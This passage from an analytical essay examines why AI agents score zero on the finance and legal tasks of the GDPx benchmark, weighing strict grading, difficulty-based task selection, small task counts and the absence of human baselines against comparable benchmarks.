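For two such domains, the probability would be about 1%. If different models could do different tasks, it would be even less likely that nearly all of them scored zero. So GDPx's finance and legal tasks probably either are harder for current models than Surge AI's tax assignments or have a stricter pass condition.

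Unclear tasks could also contribute. Scores on APEX-Agents rose after Mercor made sure each task had one well-specified answer, even though its reviewers had already checked the original tasks several times. Whether GDPx's finance and legal tasks have had a comparable audit is unknown.

The tests also differ in the software around the model. Hahn and colleagues ran each model with web search in the program its users would normally choose, while Mercor gave every model the same tools and no web access. GDPx's test conditions reportedly vary between models. Poor tools could hold a model back on a long task, but they would have to affect models from many different developers to produce zeros for every model.

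This evidence can't separate the effects of task length, number of requirements and deliberate difficulty. The three tend to increase together from one test to the next, and their values for GDPx's finance and legal tasks are unknown. DeepFinance offers the best chance of isolating the effect of the grading rule. Hahn and colleagues have ten graded attempts per task from most of the models in GDPx's launch ranking. Counting the attempts that met every criterion would show how often those models finish a 27-hour finance task without a mistake.

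## Whether a zero shows that models cannot do the work

Le Fil IA says GDPx has a clear message for companies planning to hand whole processes to agents, which is that even the best models usually fail at realistic assignments. The finance and law results seem to support this view most strongly, since nearly every model failed every attempt. But strict grading makes it harder to conclude from these zeros that models can't do finance and legal work, because nearly correct work can also score zero. Even for someone who only cares about finished work, the zeros justify that conclusion only if the tasks are fair and represent the profession, there are enough of them, and newer models would fail them too.

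### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Kan and colleagues write that they worked with specialist partners to make the tasks "truly representative of their respective domains". They also looked for tasks that the leading models solve less than 20% of the time. These aims conflict in any profession where agents can already do much of the work.

An agent can score zero whether it can do most of a firm's work or none of it. Suppose a law firm has 100 assignments, and an agent always completes 60, completes another 10 about half the time and never completes the other 30. If a data partner keeps only assignments with a success rate below 20%, those 30 remain and the agent scores zero. The agent would also score zero at another firm where it can't complete any of 100 assignments.

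Kan and colleagues respond to worries about difficulty by saying that specialists make sure a task is "hard for the right reasons". That addresses the suspicion that the tasks are tricks, but it doesn't make them representative. A task can be realistic in every detail and still be the hardest one a lawyer does all year.

A better defence is that SemiAnalysis wasn't trying to sample an ordinary week of work. Kan and colleagues point out that many tasks already don't justify paying for Fable 5.2. If cheaper models can handle routine work, the important thing to measure is how much a stronger model adds, and only hard tasks can show that. On this view, the zeros show that some tasks are still too hard for current agents, but not how much of the profession's work those agents can do.

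The 20% target also can't explain why the scores are exactly zero. A task that a model passes 10% of the time is hard enough to meet the target. If every task in a domain were like that, the chance of no passes in 57 independent attempts would be

$$0.9^{57} \approx 0.002$$

Kan and colleagues mention both cybersecurity and finance as fields where such tasks are difficult to write, yet Muse Wonder Full won in cybersecurity by a clear margin. The finance and legal tasks seem to have been much harder than the target required.

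The way partners measured difficulty could be one reason for the zeros, although no information about it was available. If a partner ran a strong model on a draft task five times or fewer, a single pass would give a success rate of at least 20%, so only tasks the model never passed would meet the "less than 20%" limit. Some easier tasks would still qualify by luck. A model that passes a task 15% of the time has a 44% chance (0.85⁵) of failing it five times in a row. Such tasks would produce occasional passes in later attempts. There were almost none, so the finance and legal domains probably contain few tasks of that kind, unless SemiAnalysis counted the screening attempts as results.

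### Benchmarks that start from the whole economy

Kan and colleagues think that other broad benchmarks cover the wrong fields. They name GDPval, a test of professional work that OpenAI released in September 2025, and Agents' Last Exam. They consider it a mistake to select domains by share of GDP or from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, because AI's impact is so uneven across the economy.

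Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) make the opposite choice in *Agents' Last Exam*. They argue that AI systems keep winning on benchmarks while core industries change surprisingly little, so tests should cover valuable work in many industries. They started from the US classification of occupations, grouped jobs that use similar software and dropped sectors whose main work isn't digital. This gave them 55 subfields in 13 industry groups, with 1,490 tasks. More than 250 experts submitted projects from their own careers that had taken days or weeks.

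Using real projects gives some protection against unrepresentative tasks, since somebody once needed the work. But Sun and colleagues also filter the tasks, accepting one only if a program or an unambiguous set of criteria can check the result. "Design an RPG game with monsters" doesn't qualify because it has no objective target, while recreating an existing game does, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original.

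Much of a lawyer's work, like the first example, has no reference output. This includes negotiating and advising a client on whether to settle a dispute. Any benchmark that relies on automatic checks will leave such work out, however carefully its designers choose the industries. GDPx's legal domain probably has the same gap. If so, a zero there would be little evidence about the quality of an agent's legal advice.

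OpenAI avoided this problem in GDPval by using human judges. According to *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents and their benchmarks, experts assess the work in GDPval, and the score is the share of wins, or of wins and ties. Agents' Last Exam uses programmed rules and reports pass rates. A GDPval score of zero for wins and ties would mean that experts never found the agent's work as good as the work they compared it with. That would be much stronger evidence that the agent can't do the job than a zero on GDPx, where no such comparison is available.

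Kan and colleagues call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for today's strongest models because OpenAI designed its tasks before agents were in common use. They also say developers still report it more often than any other general benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists an updated version, GDPval-AA, among its additional evaluations, while the company's main index uses other tests of knowledge work, including AA-Briefcase.

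This dispute about which fields to cover matters little for interpreting the zeros. Adding real estate or government to GDPx would change the overall score, but the finance score would still depend only on the tasks that Living Context wrote. Whether a zero on those tasks shows that models cannot do finance work depends on how the tasks compare with the rest of the work in the field.

*toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to match benchmark examples to the activities and skills involved in computer-based jobs. It sampled roughly 300 examples from most of the larger benchmarks and found that agent benchmarks largely measure software engineering. The same method could show whether Chakra's legal tasks cover a wide range of what lawyers do or mostly one activity, such as reviewing contracts. It would need an extra step to account for difficulty, since an easy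 contract and an extremely hard one would match the same activity.

### What outsiders can check

Kan and colleagues say that many popular benchmarks include tasks that are "downright unfair", and link to a social media post by Epoch AI. An unfair task might leave out a fact that the agent needs, or be graded against a wrong reference answer. Either fault would produce zeros however capable the models were, so GDPx has to meet the standard that Kan and colleagues apply to other benchmarks.

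A pass shows that a task can be completed as written. Models earned at least some credit in most GDPx domains, but they have few passes or none in finance and law, so outsiders have little or no evidence from the models that those tasks are possible. The partners presumably have solutions, but a partner's solution can contain the same mistake as its grading rule.

The best substitute would be a human baseline, which is how well professionals who didn't write the tasks do on them under the same conditions. None was available for GDPx's finance and legal tasks.

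Without a human baseline, it is also hard to know what a good score would be. A lawyer who met each of 50 independent criteria 98% of the time would pass only about 36% of tasks under an all-or-nothing rule. If lawyers passed 36% of Chakra's tasks, the agents' zeros would clearly show that they were missing something lawyers can do, but if lawyers passed only 2%, the zeros would mostly reflect how severe the test is.

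Records of the attempts would help too. Kan and colleagues' GDPx site has a section for "rollouts", which are complete records of what an agent did, but its contents were not available. From these records, a reader could see whether an agent overlooked a contract, ran into a broken tool, or did careful work but failed on a requirement that the instructions never mentioned. The reader would also need the task's files and its pass condition, since the record alone would not show whether the agent's answer or the reference answer was wrong.

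Benchmark designers have a good reason to keep tasks private: developers may train on public tasks, which makes later scores less meaningful. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), which introduces a fully open test of office work, notes that GDPval and Agents' Last Exam release only some of their tasks or restrict access to the reference outputs. Sun and colleagues have published 150 of their 1,490 tasks and keep 1,017 private, and the other 323 are still awaiting quality control. They report that the public tasks are representative of the whole set, so outsiders can inspect a meaningful sample while the rest stay unpublished.

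This would be hard to copy with GDPx because the benchmark is so small. If SemiAnalysis published a tenth of a 19-task domain, outsiders would see only two tasks. Even if both were fair, that would be weak evidence that the other 17 were too. Publishing half the domain would leave only nine or ten uncontaminated tasks for testing future models.

The companies involved also gain from low scores. Kan and colleagues credit recent progress in specialised benchmarks to startups that build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks for training models. Chakra Labs, probably the legal partner, sells such tasks. If every leading model scores zero in law, every leading developer has a reason to buy legal training tasks. SemiAnalysis presents difficulty as the most notable feature of GDPx.

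This doesn't mean that anyone made the tasks unfair on purpose. AI developers are demanding customers, and a company that sold them broken tasks would soon lose business. But that pressure works only if developers can examine the tasks, and no information was available on whether they can examine those in GDPx. Sun and colleagues rely instead on checks before release. Engineers run each task, and a committee of experts then confirms that the reference output is correct and the scoring limits are neither too narrow nor too loose. An account of similar checks on Chakra's and Living Context's tasks would make unfairness a less likely explanation for the zeros.

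### What 19 tasks can show

For a domain of zeros, it is easy to calculate how much the small number of tasks matters. Suppose a partner could write an endless supply of tasks like the ones in the benchmark, and a model would pass a share $p$ of them. If the model tries $n$ independent tasks once each, its chance of passing none is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still gives at least a 5% chance of a zero is

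$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model passes none of 19 tasks, its true pass rate could still be as high as 14.6%, or about one task in seven, at 95% confidence. The task counts for finance and law were not available, so the table shows how this limit changes with the number of tasks.

| Independent tasks, none passed | Highest plausible pass rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 19, the average GDPx domain | 14.6% |
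| 30 | 9.5% |
| 38, two average domains together | 7.6% |
| 160, the law tasks in the original APEX-Agents | 1.9% |

The figure for APEX-Agents is a little optimistic, because Vidgen and colleagues spread their 480 tasks over only 33 simulated projects. Tasks from the same project share files, so an agent that misunderstands one important document may fail several tasks. GDPx's tasks could overlap similarly if a partner built several around the same case.

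Three attempts per task would add some information, but less than 57 separate tasks would. If all 57 attempts in a domain were independent, the limit would fall from 14.6% to 5.1%, but an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason. In the extreme case, a model can always do 15% of a partner's possible tasks and never do the others. Its chance of a zero on 19 tasks is then 0.85¹⁹, or 4.6%, no matter how many times it tries each one. If it instead had an independent 15% chance of success on every attempt, the chance of 57 failures would be about 0.01%.

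Real attempts fall somewhere between these extremes. A standard approximation for the number of independent attempts to which $m$ attempts at each of $n$ tasks are equivalent is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 57 attempts are worth about 28.5 independent ones, and the limit is about 10%. One attempt at each of 38 different tasks would take a third fewer runs and bring the limit down to 7.6%. New tasks cost the partners more to write, of course, while SemiAnalysis only has to pay for computing time to repeat an old one.

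Testing more models doesn't solve the problem either. Twenty models with 57 attempts each make 1,140 attempts, but still at only 19 tasks. If those tasks are unusually hard, all the models will fail them.

Small samples are common in tests of long professional work because each task is expensive to write. DeepFinance has only 21 tasks, but Hahn and colleagues can still tell strong models from weak ones because they give partial credit. Partial scores would make the same comparison possible in GDPx's finance and legal domains. They wouldn't lower the upper limit on the rate of complete passes, since a nearly finished task is still not a pass.

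Le Fil IA comments that the exact scores deserve caution but the order of magnitude is informative. That is reasonable with regard to sampling error, since 19 failures out of 19 would be very surprising if agents passed half of such tasks. But choosing tasks by difficulty can change the order of magnitude too. If the partners wrote a thousand tasks in each field and models passed none, the upper limit on the pass rate would fall to 0.3%, but it would still apply only to tasks that the partners had chosen because models fail them.

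### How long the zeros might last

Le Fil IA also said on 5 November, when the top score was 12.0, that GDPx should calm people who promise to hand entire jobs to an agent by next year. Three weeks later, the top score was 19.3, about 60% higher. The binary scores in finance and law were probably still at or near zero, but that doesn't mean the models had stopped improving there.

If both leaders scored zero in finance and law, the average over the other nine domains rose from 14.7 for Opus 5.5 to 23.6 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If these averages are treated as pass rates, the odds of success rose by a factor of about 1.8. If Opus 5.5 had a 1% chance of passing any attempt in law, and the odds there rose by the same factor, GPT-6.2 Astra's chance would be about 1.8%. It would still have a roughly 36% chance of failing all 57 attempts, assuming the attempts were independent. A second zero is therefore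 weak evidence that models have not improved in law.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, welcomed GDPx for its headroom, the distance between current scores and the maximum. That headroom helped the overall score separate the November models clearly. Finance and law have the most headroom, but their scores can't be used to compare models until some models start to pass.

Agents' Last Exam had a similar result in June 2026. On the hardest tier of tasks, the common combinations of a model and the software that runs it fully passed less than 1% on average, and most agents were close to zero. The best combination, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the company's Codex software, passed fewer than 10%. The same combination had already reached 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

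Sun and colleagues also include easier tiers, which make a near-zero result more informative. GPT-5.5 scored below 50% on the easiest tier, so its low score on the hardest didn't mean that it failed at every kind of professional work. The easier tiers can also show progress before scores on the hardest one rise. In GDPx's finance and legal domains, only the partial scores can show such progress.

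Low scores on a hard test can become outdated quickly. Artificial Analysis has moved Terminal-Bench 2.1 to its list of legacy evaluations and now uses version 4.0 in its main index. Kan and colleagues consider even version 4.0 saturated, meaning the best models score close to the maximum. Progress in law may be slower, because legal memos are harder to check than Terminal-Bench tasks, which makes it harder for developers to train models on similar work.

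No scores for Agents' Last Exam from after June were available. GPT-5.5, its leader in June, is several generations old, so the June results are a poor guide to what GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2 could do on the hardest tier. A new score would also need careful comparison with the old one, because Sun and colleagues keep adding tasks and plan to gradually replace public tasks with private ones. Measuring improvement would require running the new models on the tasks that the June models failed.
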